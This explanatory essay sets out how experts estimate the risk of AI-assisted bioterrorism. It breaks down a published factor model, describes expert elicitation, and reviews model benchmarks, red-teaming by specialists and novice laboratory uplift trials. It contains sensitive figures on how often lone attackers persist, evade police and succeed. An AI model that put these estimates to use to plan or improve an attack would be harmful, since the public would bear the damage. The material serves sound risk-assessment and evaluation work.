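# Technical experts and terrorism scholars in assessing the risk of AI misuse

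## What an AI misuse risk estimate contains and who supplies it

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. An estimate of misuse risk gives the probability of such harm within some period, usually a year, and often the expected number of deaths. Governments and AI companies want these estimates because they must decide how strong a model's safeguards should be, and they cannot infer the danger to the public directly from a test score. The most detailed published estimates concern biological attacks.

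One estimate comes from *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity about the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Models turned out to have reached that level already.

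The condition in this claim concerns a machine's ability to answer virologists' questions, but the outcome also depends on people. A deliberate epidemic requires someone who wants to cause one, prefers it to easier kinds of violence, and keeps working until they succeed. Anyone who raises their estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% therefore holds some belief about attackers, whether or not they have ever studied one. The figure may also include accidents. Parry, Williams and colleagues counted laboratory leaks as human-caused in a later survey on the same subject, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

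Suppose, for simplicity, that the whole figure refers to deliberate attacks. One respondent might reach the fivefold rise by assuming that AI makes each attempt five times more likely to succeed while the number of attempts stays the same. Another might assume that the chance of success only doubles, but that two and a half times as many people try because the project no longer looks hopeless. Although they give the same answer, evidence that refuted one respondent's assumptions might not affect the other's. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates that AI could raise the annual risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, using a model with separate entries for the share of people able to make a virus and the share who would try.

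### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Security analysts had a way of splitting such numbers long before language models. In the form that the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) applies to AI, it reads:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat = Intent × Capability

Intent is an actor's aim to cause a given kind of harm by a given means. Capability is what the actor could do if they tried. A group that wants to start a plague but has no idea how has only intent, while a university virologist almost always has only capability.

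The US Department of Homeland Security's *DHS Risk Lexicon* (2010) defines threat as the likelihood that an adversary attempts an attack, which depends on the adversary's intent and capability; vulnerability as the likelihood that an attempted attack succeeds; and consequence as the effect of the attack, such as the number of deaths. In the lexicon's example, an attack on a facility has a 5% chance of being attempted. The guards have a 10% chance of failing to stop it, and the security equipment has a 30% chance. An attempted attack therefore succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%, and the overall probability of a successful attack is 0.05 × 0.03, or 0.15%.

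Doubling either the 5% or the 30% has the same effect on the result, but an engineer can find only the 30% by repeatedly testing the equipment.

Better technical help from AI raises both an attacker's capability, which belongs to threat, and the chance that an attempt succeeds, which belongs to vulnerability. An estimator who includes the same improvement under both counts it twice. The simplest remedy is to count everyone who starts a serious attack, skilled or not, and to put all the effects of skill into the chance of success. That count is the attempt rate, usually given as the number of people per million who start a serious attempt each year. AI can still raise this rate by drawing in people who would otherwise not have tried, but the estimator has to argue for that increase separately.

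The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found risk as "a function of" threat, vulnerability and consequences a "philosophically suitable framework", which leaves open whether the three should be multiplied. The Federation of American Scientists calls the product of the three a heuristic and warns that its factors are not independent. The chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance of success given an attempt equals the chance of a successful attack even when the two are related, but dependence becomes a problem when an analyst changes one factor and holds the others fixed. DHS notes that fences and checkpoints can deter partly by reducing an adversary's confidence of success, so a measure that lowers vulnerability may also lower threat.

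Multiplying intent by capability is harder to justify, because the two may be correlated. In a hypothetical country of 100 million people where one person in a thousand could make a dangerous pathogen and one in a million would want to use it, 100,000 people are able and 100 are willing. If the two traits are independent, the expected number of people with both is 0.1. If AI raises the able share to one in ten, the expected number rises to 10. But if people with years of scientific training are less (or more) likely to want to commit mass murder, the starting figure of 0.1 is wrong, and no laboratory test can reveal why.

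### Uplift, base rates and elicitation

Uplift is the increase in an actor's chance of success due to AI, compared with the tools they would otherwise use, which for most people include a search engine. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a trial in which 25% of novices with language models completed a set of laboratory tasks, against 5% of novices with the internet alone. The uplift there is 20 percentage points, or a factor of five. Given that result, their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, which is much less than a fivefold increase.

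The natural starting point for the other half of an estimate is a base rate, which is how often a kind of event has happened in a defined population and period. If an imaginary country of 50 million people saw two attempted attacks with pathogens in 20 years, its base rate is two per billion person-years, or 0.002 per million people per year. Nearly all the judgment goes into deciding which events to count. The set of past events from which an analyst takes the base rate is called the reference class. Suppose the analyst decides that pathogens are too narrow a class and also counts every deliberate mass poisoning, which brings the total to 40. The base rate is then twenty times higher, although the analyst has learned nothing new about anyone's intentions.

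The method works even less well for very rare events. DHS accepts that historical frequency generally cannot give a precise probability for a catastrophic terrorist attack, and it also allows probability to mean a degree of belief based on the available evidence. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting such beliefs. A facilitator might ask ten terrorism scholars, separately, how many people in a million would start a biological attack in a given year. Each scholar gives a middle estimate and a 90% credible interval, which is a range they believe has a 90% chance of containing the true number. They then read one another's reasons and revise their estimates, and the facilitator takes the median. The procedure can remove some confusion and some deference to the loudest person, but it cannot add knowledge that none of the scholars has.

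### Who knows what

Technical experts, such as virologists, chemists, security engineers and AI evaluators, know about what other people can build or do. They can run experiments, which gives them a large advantage over everyone else involved in the estimate. An AI evaluator runs capability evaluations, which test what a system can do or help a person do, and can repeat them on the next model. A virologist knows which steps of a procedure go wrong in practice and how much of the work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and from skilled colleagues and find hard to write down. But technical experts seldom see attackers. The novices in a laboratory trial are volunteers who work openly with materials the researchers give them, so they don't have to hide their work from a landlord or worry that a supplier will call the police. Virologists also spend their careers among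 scientists, and meet few people who want to start an epidemic.

Terrorism scholars study violent actors, their aims and organisation, and how they choose their methods. They reconstruct cases from court records and the attackers' own writings, interview former members of violent groups, and compile databases of attacks from news reports. This work is the main public source of base rates, but it misses plans that people dropped without telling anyone. Scholars' evidence on AI is still limited. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, reviewing the field in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, finds that work on current misuse relies mainly on open-source intelligence and the monitoring of online platforms, and deals largely with propaganda. Watching extremists make images with AI shows that they have taken up the tool, but not whether any of them would attempt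 a biological weapon or whether a chatbot's laboratory advice was any good. Few terrorism scholars have the training to judge that advice.

Intelligence analysts study many of the same actors using sources that scholars lack, such as intercepted messages, informants and captured documents. They may hold the only direct evidence of intent in a particular case, such as a discussion inside a group about whether to pursue a weapon, or an inquiry to a scientist who then reported it. But a person who plans alone and talks to nobody leaves them little to intercept. Outsiders also usually get the analysts' conclusion without the evidence, expressed in rough bands of likelihood such as "remote", "unlikely" and "even chance", which DHS lists among the customary terms. A modeller who needs an attempt rate per million people therefore has to guess what number "unlikely" stood for.

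Superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts, most of them identified through tournaments on geopolitical questions. They work with evidence that others supply. They look for a base rate, adjust it for the particulars of the case, and revise their estimate when new information arrives. They are practised at distinguishing a 2% probability from a 10% one, which many specialists have never had to do. However, most of their practice is on questions that are settled within months. Like anyone else, they can also misunderstand a laboratory procedure and give a very precise estimate based on that misunderstanding.

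### Trust between specialists

No one in these groups can check a whole estimate alone. Philosophers and sociologists have studied this problem in general terms, with ordinary science in mind.

Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, argued in "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990) that a research community often does better when its members spread themselves over different approaches than when each pursues whichever looks most promising. Members who spread out this way have to depend on what others report. In *The Advancement of Science* (1993), Kitcher considered how much authority one scientist should grant another. A scientist can compare a colleague's past answers with what the scientist already knows, or rely on the verdict of a third person whose judgment has already passed such a check. Both methods are of limited use here, because a virologist and a terrorism scholar have few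 questions in common on which to compare answers, and few mutual colleagues.

In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), Alvin Goldman considered the harder case of a novice facing two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their competence (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and their track records. People who estimate misuse risk are novices in one half of their own subject, so the list applies to them as much as to the minister who reads their estimate.

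Track records, which Goldman thought might be the novice's best evidence, help very little in judging estimates of misuse risk. If one forecaster puts the annual risk of a catastrophic epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% on the first estimate and 86% on the second. Ten years without one would therefore barely favour one forecaster over the other. There are useful records on related questions, such as the results of laboratory trials, but they test only the technical half of the estimate.

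Credentials also mislead, because each covers one field and a risk estimate draws on several. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which summarizes the survey behind the 0.3% and 1.5% figures, classifies its experts only by expertise in biosecurity and in wet-lab biology. Some of the biosecurity specialists may well have known a lot about terrorism, but readers cannot tell how many did. Goldman insisted that additional experts who agree add weight only to the extent that their views are independent. If twenty biologists base their view of terrorists on the same two famous cases, their agreement on that question counts for little more than one opinion. Experts' interests can bias estimates in either direction. An evaluator at an AI company has an employer with a product to sell, while a biosecurity researcher's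 grants may depend on continuing alarm.

That leaves the experts' arguments, which a novice can learn to judge better. The sociologists of science Harry Collins and Robert Evans use the term interactional expertise for enough command of a field's language to talk with its practitioners as one of them, without being able to do the work. They call the ability to do the work contributory expertise. People acquire interactional expertise through long conversation with specialists; reading the literature is not enough. Collins and Evans test for it with an imitation game, similar to the Turing test, in which a judge who has the expertise questions one person who has it and another who may only talk as if they did. *Expertise revisited I* (2016) describes their first trials, which involved colour-blind people and people with perfect pitch. Colour-blind people, who have spent their lives among others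 talking about colour, could pass as having normal sight, but people without perfect pitch, who had seldom heard anyone discuss it, could not pass as having it.

Passing such a test is no evidence of skill with probabilities, and fluency may make a person more persuasive when wrong. Interactional expertise is useful in a misuse assessment because it lets a person ask someone in the other field the right question and notice when the answer doesn't address it. A terrorism scholar who has spent a year talking with virologists can ask which step someone working alone, with no supervisor to consult, would fail at. A virologist who has spent as long talking with terrorism scholars can ask whether the plotters in a scholar's files gave up because the biology was too hard or because a bomb would serve their purpose.

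## Sorting an estimate into technical claims and claims about people

Specialists who can question each other still have to agree on which parts of an estimate each is responsible for. They can't split responsibility for a single figure such as 0.3% a year, so the estimator writes it as a product of factors, asks what evidence would change each factor, and labels each one technical, about people, or mixed.

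The first step is to define the event. "A biological attack" is too loose, because two people could agree on its probability while one had a poisoned salad bar in mind and the other a pandemic. The definition should state who attacks, what counts as success, and over what period. The next step is to put the factors in order, with each conditional on the ones before it. For instance, the chance of evading the police must be the chance for someone who has already made the pathogen, and who is probably more careful than the average plotter. The units must also be consistent. Multiplying the number of people by attempts per person per year and by successes per attempt gives successes per year.

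For each factor, the estimator then imagines having to persuade a sceptic that the number is ten times too high. The factor is technical if the persuasive evidence would be a laboratory trial, a capability evaluation or a price list, and about people if it would be court files, interviews with former extremists or an informant's report. Often the evidence would include both kinds, in which case the estimator should split the factor if possible and otherwise give it to two specialists together. The same steps work for models of AI-assisted cybercrime.

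A factor's name doesn't reliably show whether it involves technical claims or claims about people. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorts misuse by what a model can do, who might misuse it (the "threat source") and under what conditions (the "environment"). But for biological risk, its environments are types of actor graded by skill and resources, and its threat sources are scenarios such as modifying a pathogen to make it more harmful. These entries describe what attackers could do, though a reader going by the headings might think they dealt with attackers' motives.

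### The GovAI model and its baseline

Righetti's model, published by the AI policy nonprofit GovAI, is a good one to practise on because it gives nearly every factor both a value and a range. It covers only epidemics caused by attackers who work alone or in groups of up to five, without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. An attack counts as an epidemic if a contagious pathogen kills more than 10,000 people within three years. These limits exclude state weapons programmes and anthrax, which does not spread from person to person. They also exclude Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway, because more than five of its members worked on weapons.

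The model multiplies six factors:

Expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

| Factor | Meaning | Evidence that would change it | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: number of actors | People with the relevant education and enough money to try | Degree statistics, wealth surveys, equipment prices | Mixed, mostly demographic |
| L: laboratory success | Share who could make a known virus, given a working laboratory and no police | Trials with novices; records of how long plotters keep going | Mixed |
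| O: operational success | Share of those who would also succeed outside ideal conditions | Tests of suppliers' checks; police and court records | Mixed |
| R: radicalisation rate | Share who would spend at least a month of a given year trying to make a virus to cause an epidemic | Case files, interviews, intelligence | About people |
| E: escalation | Chance that a release kills more than 10,000 people | Virology and epidemiology | Mostly technical |
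| D: deaths | Deaths if it does | Records of natural epidemics | Technical |

The first four factors have different values for three groups: people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else who could afford the equipment. The values below come from the parts of the report that estimate each factor.

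| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| O | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| People able to do it (A × L × O) | 19,500 | 52,000 | 26,000 |
| R, per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Successful releases per year | 0.00585 | 0.00156 | 0.00026 |

The bottom row adds up to 0.00767 expected releases a year. For numbers this small, that is almost equal to the chance that someone in any of the groups releases a virus in a given year, which is therefore about 0.77%. Multiplying by the 20% chance that a release becomes an epidemic gives 0.153%, close to the published baseline of 0.15%.

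Multiplying 0.153% by the model's 2.5 million deaths gives about 3,800 deaths a year, nearly twice the published 2,000. The published figure is the median of 100,000 simulations in which each factor varies over its range. The 2.5 million is closer to a mean, since the range for deaths runs from 100,000 to 10 million and its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1 million. Using 1 million gives about 1,500 deaths a year.

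The report's summary tables label operational success as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", with 67% for PhDs and 33% for the other two groups. But the model uses these numbers as success rates, and according to the text, PhDs get the higher rate because they have more plausible reasons for ordering laboratory supplies. The summary also doubles the laboratory success rate of the "others" to 0.1%. Using the summary's values as success rates gives a baseline of 0.173%.

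Someone who took the label literally would subtract each share from 100% and get almost the same baseline, 0.167%, because the errors for the three groups happen to cancel. But the PhDs' share of the risk would fall from 70% to 36%, and STEM graduates would become the most dangerous group. A policymaker who relied on the wrong version might put too little effort into watching professional laboratories.

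The order of multiplication also affects what a specialist can check. The model first estimates how many people could succeed, then how many of them would try. Suppose instead that the radicalisation rate applies to everyone in a group, skilled or not. Multiplying A by R then gives the number of serious attempts a year: 0.045 by PhDs, 0.6 by STEM graduates and 2 by others. A terrorism scholar can compare the worldwide total, between two and three a year, with case files. If that looks far too high, either the radicalisation rates are too high or they hold only for people who already have the skills. PhDs make under 2% of these attempts but account for 76% of the successful releases, because 13% of their attempts succeed, compared with 0.26% for STEM graduates.

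### Factors that mix skill with motive

Even the count of actors contains a claim about terrorists. To count PhDs, Righetti multiplies 2,600 new American graduates a year by 16 year-groups (after discounting older ones, whose skills may be out of date), by 0.6 for the share who could pay for the equipment, and by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. This gives about 87,000, which Righetti raises to 150,000 after rounding and comparing it with private estimates.

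The 0.6 depends partly on how old attackers are, because young people have less money. The ages of 476 Americans who joined foreign terrorist organisations would have justified a much lower figure. Righetti gave these ages only about half weight because Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", was 35 to 55 during his attacks, and Bruce Ivins, the anthrax researcher suspected of the 2001 letter attacks, was 55. Government statistics include the number of degrees, but they don't show which of these cases a future bioterrorist would resemble.

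Laboratory success sounds purely technical, and a virologist might expect to estimate it alone. But the chance of making a virus depends on how long a person keeps trying, which the model calls perseverance. Righetti assumes that each doubling of the time required roughly halves the number of people still at work. Of those who put in one month, 32% reach three months, 16% reach six and 8% reach a year. The survey by Williams and colleagues supplies the technical half: its median respondent gave a STEM graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. Putting the two together gives:

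- 16% of people stop between three and six months, and 0.8% of them succeed: 0.13%
- 8% stop between six months and a year, and 3.5% of them succeed: 0.28%
- 8% carry on for a year or more, and 7% of them succeed: 0.56%

The total is 0.97%, close to the model's 1%, and more than half of it comes from the few who last a year, so the result is sensitive to the assumption about persistence. The model's range for the share who reach a year is 2% to 30%. Moving the persistence estimates from the low end of their ranges to the high end, with the laboratory figures unchanged, raises the overall success rate from 0.42% to 2.6%. A laboratory trial of fixed length cannot reduce this uncertainty, because it gives volunteers a deadline and a reason to stay.

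Perseverance mixes technical claims with claims about people, because skill affects motivation. People lose heart when their experiments keep failing. The model gives all three groups the same perseverance, although Righetti accepts that PhDs may keep going longer because they expect to succeed. Policing also affects the figure. Rose Hadshar, who collected much of the evidence, estimated how long 13 plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons had lasted, along with 14 other plots by lone actors. Many of them ended because the police arrested the plotter. If an analyst counts those arrests as a loss of perseverance and also includes the risk of arrest under operational success, the model lowers the attacker's chance of success twice for the same risk. The records also leave out people who quietly gave up early, which biases the perseverance figure too high.

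Operational success covers getting materials that suppliers may refuse to sell, setting up a clean laboratory, avoiding the police and spreading the pathogen. The historical evidence doesn't separate these very different problems. A database of CBRN plots by violent non-state actors records 581 attempts to obtain a weapon, of which 263 succeeded. Among individuals seeking biological agents, 10 of 48 succeeded. A plotter who could not keep his equipment sterile and one whose brother reported him to the police both count as failures.

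A technical expert can test the first kind of failure, for example by checking how well suppliers screen their customers. Terrorism scholars know more about the second. One study that Righetti cites found that 26% of lone attackers had revealed specific intentions beforehand. An AI system might help a plotter with logistics without stopping him from boasting about the plan, so a single adjustment to operational success could easily be wrong. The model would be better with two factors, one for assembling and using what the attack needs and one for escaping notice while doing so.

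The escalation estimate includes a smaller claim about people. Righetti multiplies a 40% chance that known viruses include one able to cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker identifies it, and an 80% chance that it then spreads, and rounds the result up from 16% to 20%. Virologists and epidemiologists can debate the 40% and the 80%, but the 50% depends on who the attacker is and how they choose a virus.

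### Which factor drives the uncertainty

Each factor has a 90% credible interval, and the widths of these intervals show where better evidence would help most. The calculation is short if each factor follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. A 90% interval then covers 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the middle, or 3.29 in all. For an interval from a to b, the standard deviation of the logarithm is

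σ = ln(b/a) / 3.29

and its square is the log-variance. When independent factors multiply, their log-variances add. For the radicalisation rate among PhDs, which runs from 0.03 to 3 per million, ln(100) is 4.61, σ is 1.40 and the log-variance is 1.96.

| Factor | PhDs: interval | Log-variance | Share | STEM graduates: interval | Log-variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000–400,000 | 0.49 | 15% | 10–40 million | 0.18 | 5% |
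| L | 5–50% | 0.49 | 15% | 0.1–4% | 1.26 | 32% |
| O | 40–100% | 0.08 | 2% | 10–70% | 0.35 | 9% |
| R (per million) | 0.03–3 | 1.96 | 61% | 0.003–0.3 | 1.96 | 50% |
| E | 10–40% | 0.18 | 6% | 10–40% | 0.18 | 5% |
| Total | | 3.19 | | | 3.92 | |

The radicalisation rate accounts for about 61% of the uncertainty in the chance that someone with a PhD causes an epidemic, and about 50% for a STEM graduate. For the chance of a successful release, which leaves out escalation, the figures are 65% and 52%. The method agrees well with Righetti's simulations where the two can be compared. For a release by someone with a PhD, it implies that the top of the 90% interval is about 300 times the bottom, which matches the published interval of 0.02% to 6%.

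These shares are easier to interpret as the amount the interval would narrow if a factor were known exactly. For an epidemic caused by a PhD, the top of the interval is about 360 times the bottom. That ratio would fall only to about 210 if technical experts settled laboratory and operational success, but to 39 if someone settled the radicalisation rate. For STEM graduates, settling laboratory and operational success would help nearly as much as settling the radicalisation rate. The ratio would fall from about 675 to 150 in the first case and to 100 in the second. Laboratory trials with novices are therefore worthwhile, although they would also need to measure perseverance, which on the figures above accounts for about a quarter of the log-variance in STEM graduates' laboratory success.

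For simplicity, the calculation treats success rates as lognormal and the factors as independent. A lognormal distribution allows impossible success rates above 100%, and Righetti used a beta distribution for factors of that kind. The choice hardly affects the result for PhDs, because operational success contributes so little to the total uncertainty. The assumption of independence is more doubtful. If the groups most able to make a virus are also the most inclined to try, the total uncertainty is larger than the table shows and can't be split into separate shares for each factor.

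The intervals are also one person's judgment, and too narrow an interval makes a factor look unimportant. The experts Righetti interviewed disagreed sharply about laboratory success. Some thought even a biology PhD would struggle to recreate a virus outside their own specialty, while others thought most novices could do it with online resources and courses. Widening the PhDs' interval for laboratory success to between 1% and 90% would cut the radicalisation rate's share from 61% to 43%, which would still be the largest share, but only narrowly.

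The answer also depends on what is being estimated. The intervals for deaths and for the radicalisation rate both span a factor of 100, so each contributes 38% of the uncertainty in expected deaths from an attack by a PhD. A government worried mainly about the worst outcomes has as much reason to ask an epidemiologist about severity as to ask a terrorism scholar about intent.

### What eleven reviewers made of it

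Righetti had six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters review the model in March and April 2025. They read a draft that explained the reasoning, then gave their own 5th and 95th percentiles for every factor. The survey tool showed them the estimate their answers implied, and they could give a different one as their final "all things considered" estimate. They also saw a summary of one another's answers and could revise their own. Righetti advised them to spend about five hours on the forecasts, and paid the experts $1,000 and the superforecasters $400.

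Their median estimate for the baseline was 0.1% a year (range 0.01% to 1%), compared with Righetti's 0.15%. The experts alone gave 0.2%. They also thought about 75,000 people could make and use a known virus, compared with Righetti's 89,000. Individual answers varied much more than these medians suggest, and in several cases two reviewers' 90% intervals did not overlap. The intervals were wider for questions about consequences than for questions about skills. The median interval spanned about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the chance of an epidemic, and three for expected deaths.

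The agreement between the medians may offer only limited reassurance, because the reviewers had seen Righetti's numbers and people tend to stay near a number they have just read. Righetti accepted this risk of bias in return for better-informed answers. Respondents to the larger survey by Williams and colleagues had not seen the model, which avoids this problem, and the survey's baseline of 0.3% is close. But that survey set a higher death toll and was not limited to lone attackers, so the two numbers are estimates of different risks.

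The choice of reviewers also matters for the radicalisation rate, which drives so much of the uncertainty. Only one reviewer, Gary Ackerman, has a listed post in the study of terrorism. He founded the unconventional weapons division of START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. The other experts include a biochemist, a molecular biologist and a biostatistician. Some of them have worked on bioterrorism for years, but the panel was better equipped to correct the laboratory figures than the radicalisation rate. The superforecasters put that rate somewhat higher than Righetti did for all three groups, with an interval about three times higher for STEM graduates.

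### Does multiplying guesses give false precision?

Multiplying six guesses and reporting the result to two significant figures can make it look like a measurement. One of Righetti's reviewers worried that the process "would compound any errors in estimation". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that earlier likelihood estimates were "heavily contested" because they needed so many assumptions, and suggests that the lack of reliable risk estimates helps explain why human uplift studies are so common for CBRN threats.

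Errors compound when factors are multiplied, but less than people tend to expect. Suppose each of five factors has a 90% interval that extends a factor of three above and below its middle value. If every factor were wrong by that much in the same direction, the product would be off by a factor of 243. If the errors are independent, some are too high and others too low, and the 90% interval for the product extends only a factor of about 12 each way. That is still wide, so quoting 0.15% without the published range of 0.02% to 1.4% gives a false impression. The fault is in omitting the range. A single number guessed without any factors would be just as uncertain, and people would be less likely to notice.

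Errors that all go in the same direction are more serious, and dividing an event into stages can produce them. People often forget that someone who has passed the early stages is more likely to pass the later ones, or they hesitate to give any stage a probability close to 100%. Righetti warned the reviewers about this "multiple-stage fallacy". For example, one of the rough calculations behind the estimate of operational success assumes four steps, each with a 30% chance of failure, which gives an overall success rate of 24%. With no new information about attackers, an analyst who split the same work into eight steps and kept the 30% would get 6%.

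The remedy is to estimate each stage for the people who reach it. Righetti does this in the text, raising novices' operational success from about 20% to 50%, but the tables use 26% or 33%. Using 50% for both groups without PhDs raises the baseline from 0.153% to 0.187%. The difference is small because people with PhDs account for most of the baseline risk, but it would matter much more if AI helped novices.

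Critics seldom mention that the 0.15% is a median, whereas a decision-maker who is uncertain about a probability should use the mean. Someone who thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1% should act as if it were 0.55%. If the model's results are roughly lognormal, a median of 0.15% with a range from 0.02% to 1.4% implies a mean of about 0.35%. On the model's own assumptions, the median therefore understates the risk by a factor of more than two.

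The best argument for splitting an estimate into factors is that it shows where people disagree. *Dark Speculation* (2025) credits the AI risk analyst Holden Karnofsky with the idea that few people both know how to make a bioweapon and want to use one, and that AI could give the skills to people who already have the motive. Righetti's model, by contrast, assumes that biology PhDs now radicalise at ten times the rate of STEM graduates, partly because people who expect to succeed have more reason to try. Four of the reviewers argued that people with technical degrees are less likely to radicalise, and two argued the opposite. If PhDs had the same rate as STEM graduates, the model's baseline would fall from 0.153% to 0.048%. A study of past attackers' education and careers might settle this dispute, but experiments on AI systems would not.

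This defence works only when people mean the same thing by a factor. One reviewer could not separate operational from laboratory success because the two were "too intertwined", and another doubted that operational success was a useful parameter. If one reviewer includes the risk of arrest in operational success and gives 20%, while another considers only logistics and gives 60%, they may not disagree. The facilitator has to ask each what would make an attacker fail at that stage before comparing their numbers.

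## What technical experts can establish about help from AI

Technical experts can study only some of the ways an attacker might fail. They use four main kinds of test: knowledge benchmarks, red-teaming by specialists, planning exercises, and randomised trials in which novices work in a laboratory. Each kind is generally slower, more expensive and closer to what an attacker would have to do than the one before. Even laboratory trials leave out much of what an attack would involve, so anyone who uses a result in a risk estimate has to make assumptions about the rest.

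### Knowledge benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with an agreed way of marking the answers. The best known in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio introduced in 2025. Virology experts developed and reviewed its 279 questions about laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Most include images. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats it as a measure of relevant knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

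Experts average about 22% on the test. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Newer models do better. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54% for an OpenAI model from June 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from September 2026, gives 58%. The test no longer separates the leading models well. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored higher than its Opus 5 on the current version (59% to 55%) but lower on the older one (56% to 59%).

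A model that can't answer a virologist's questions probably can't coach a novice through the work, so while experts still outscored models, companies could use low scores on such tests to help rule out danger. METR points out that companies can no longer make this argument. A high score is less informative, because it supports a conclusion about attackers only if a novice would know what to ask, notice a wrong answer, and be able to act on a right one.

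Some newer benchmarks test judgment as well as knowledge. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records that a real laboratory had at each of 20 decision points and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best two met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratory's actual decisions. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the necessary knowledge but had failed to apply it. The laboratory's choice may not have been the only sensible one, so the score could be too harsh. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in November 2026 because existing benchmarks use images selected for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results.

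Researchers can also give the questions to people who have an AI to help them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested novices this way on eight sets of computer-based problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, which suggests that the novices' involvement made the answers worse. The uplift from AI was large, but it was measured on questions, so it doesn't show how many of the novices could have done the experiments.

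### Red-teaming and planning exercises

In red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and see how much a model helps them. Anthropic asked experts to rate Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two of the chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. With so few raters, the result could depend on which chemists were chosen.

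The experts rated the attack scenarios they had developed with the model as largely feasible. But they had steered the model, so their plans are weak evidence of what anyone else could produce with it. When Anthropic gave similar instructions to its own STEM fellows, reviewers judged the resulting plans only marginally feasible. The model made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more and presented guesses as figures, which users who knew how to challenge it were more likely to notice. SecureBio likewise found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help but still needed human judgment.

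A red-team rating also depends on whether an expert can tell from reading a plan that it would work. The expert has to imagine not knowing things they have known for many years.

Planning exercises compare groups of people on the same problem. In one that Anthropic ran with Frontier Design Group, five teams had 16 hours to devise a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using language models, and two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This is some evidence that AI can stand in for specialised knowledge at the planning stage. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without AI, but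 the evidence would be stronger if other teams had tried it that way.

Anthropic used a control group in a virology planning trial of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on that model's system card, the control group scored 0.27 on average and the group with the most capable version scored 0.68. But plans made with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 with an older model. If a single critical failure is enough to ruin a project, a plan's score can rise substantially while its chance of working stays near zero.

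### Active Site's laboratory trial

The nonprofit Active Site ran the largest laboratory trial so far, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial's design and results. Righetti was one of the paper's senior authors. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

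Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks, which together represent the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, worked alone, and couldn't ask another person for help. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 at the start, and GPT-5 from August. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests.

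Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So few people finished that the data are consistent both with AI cutting a novice's chances by three quarters and with AI more than doubling them. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

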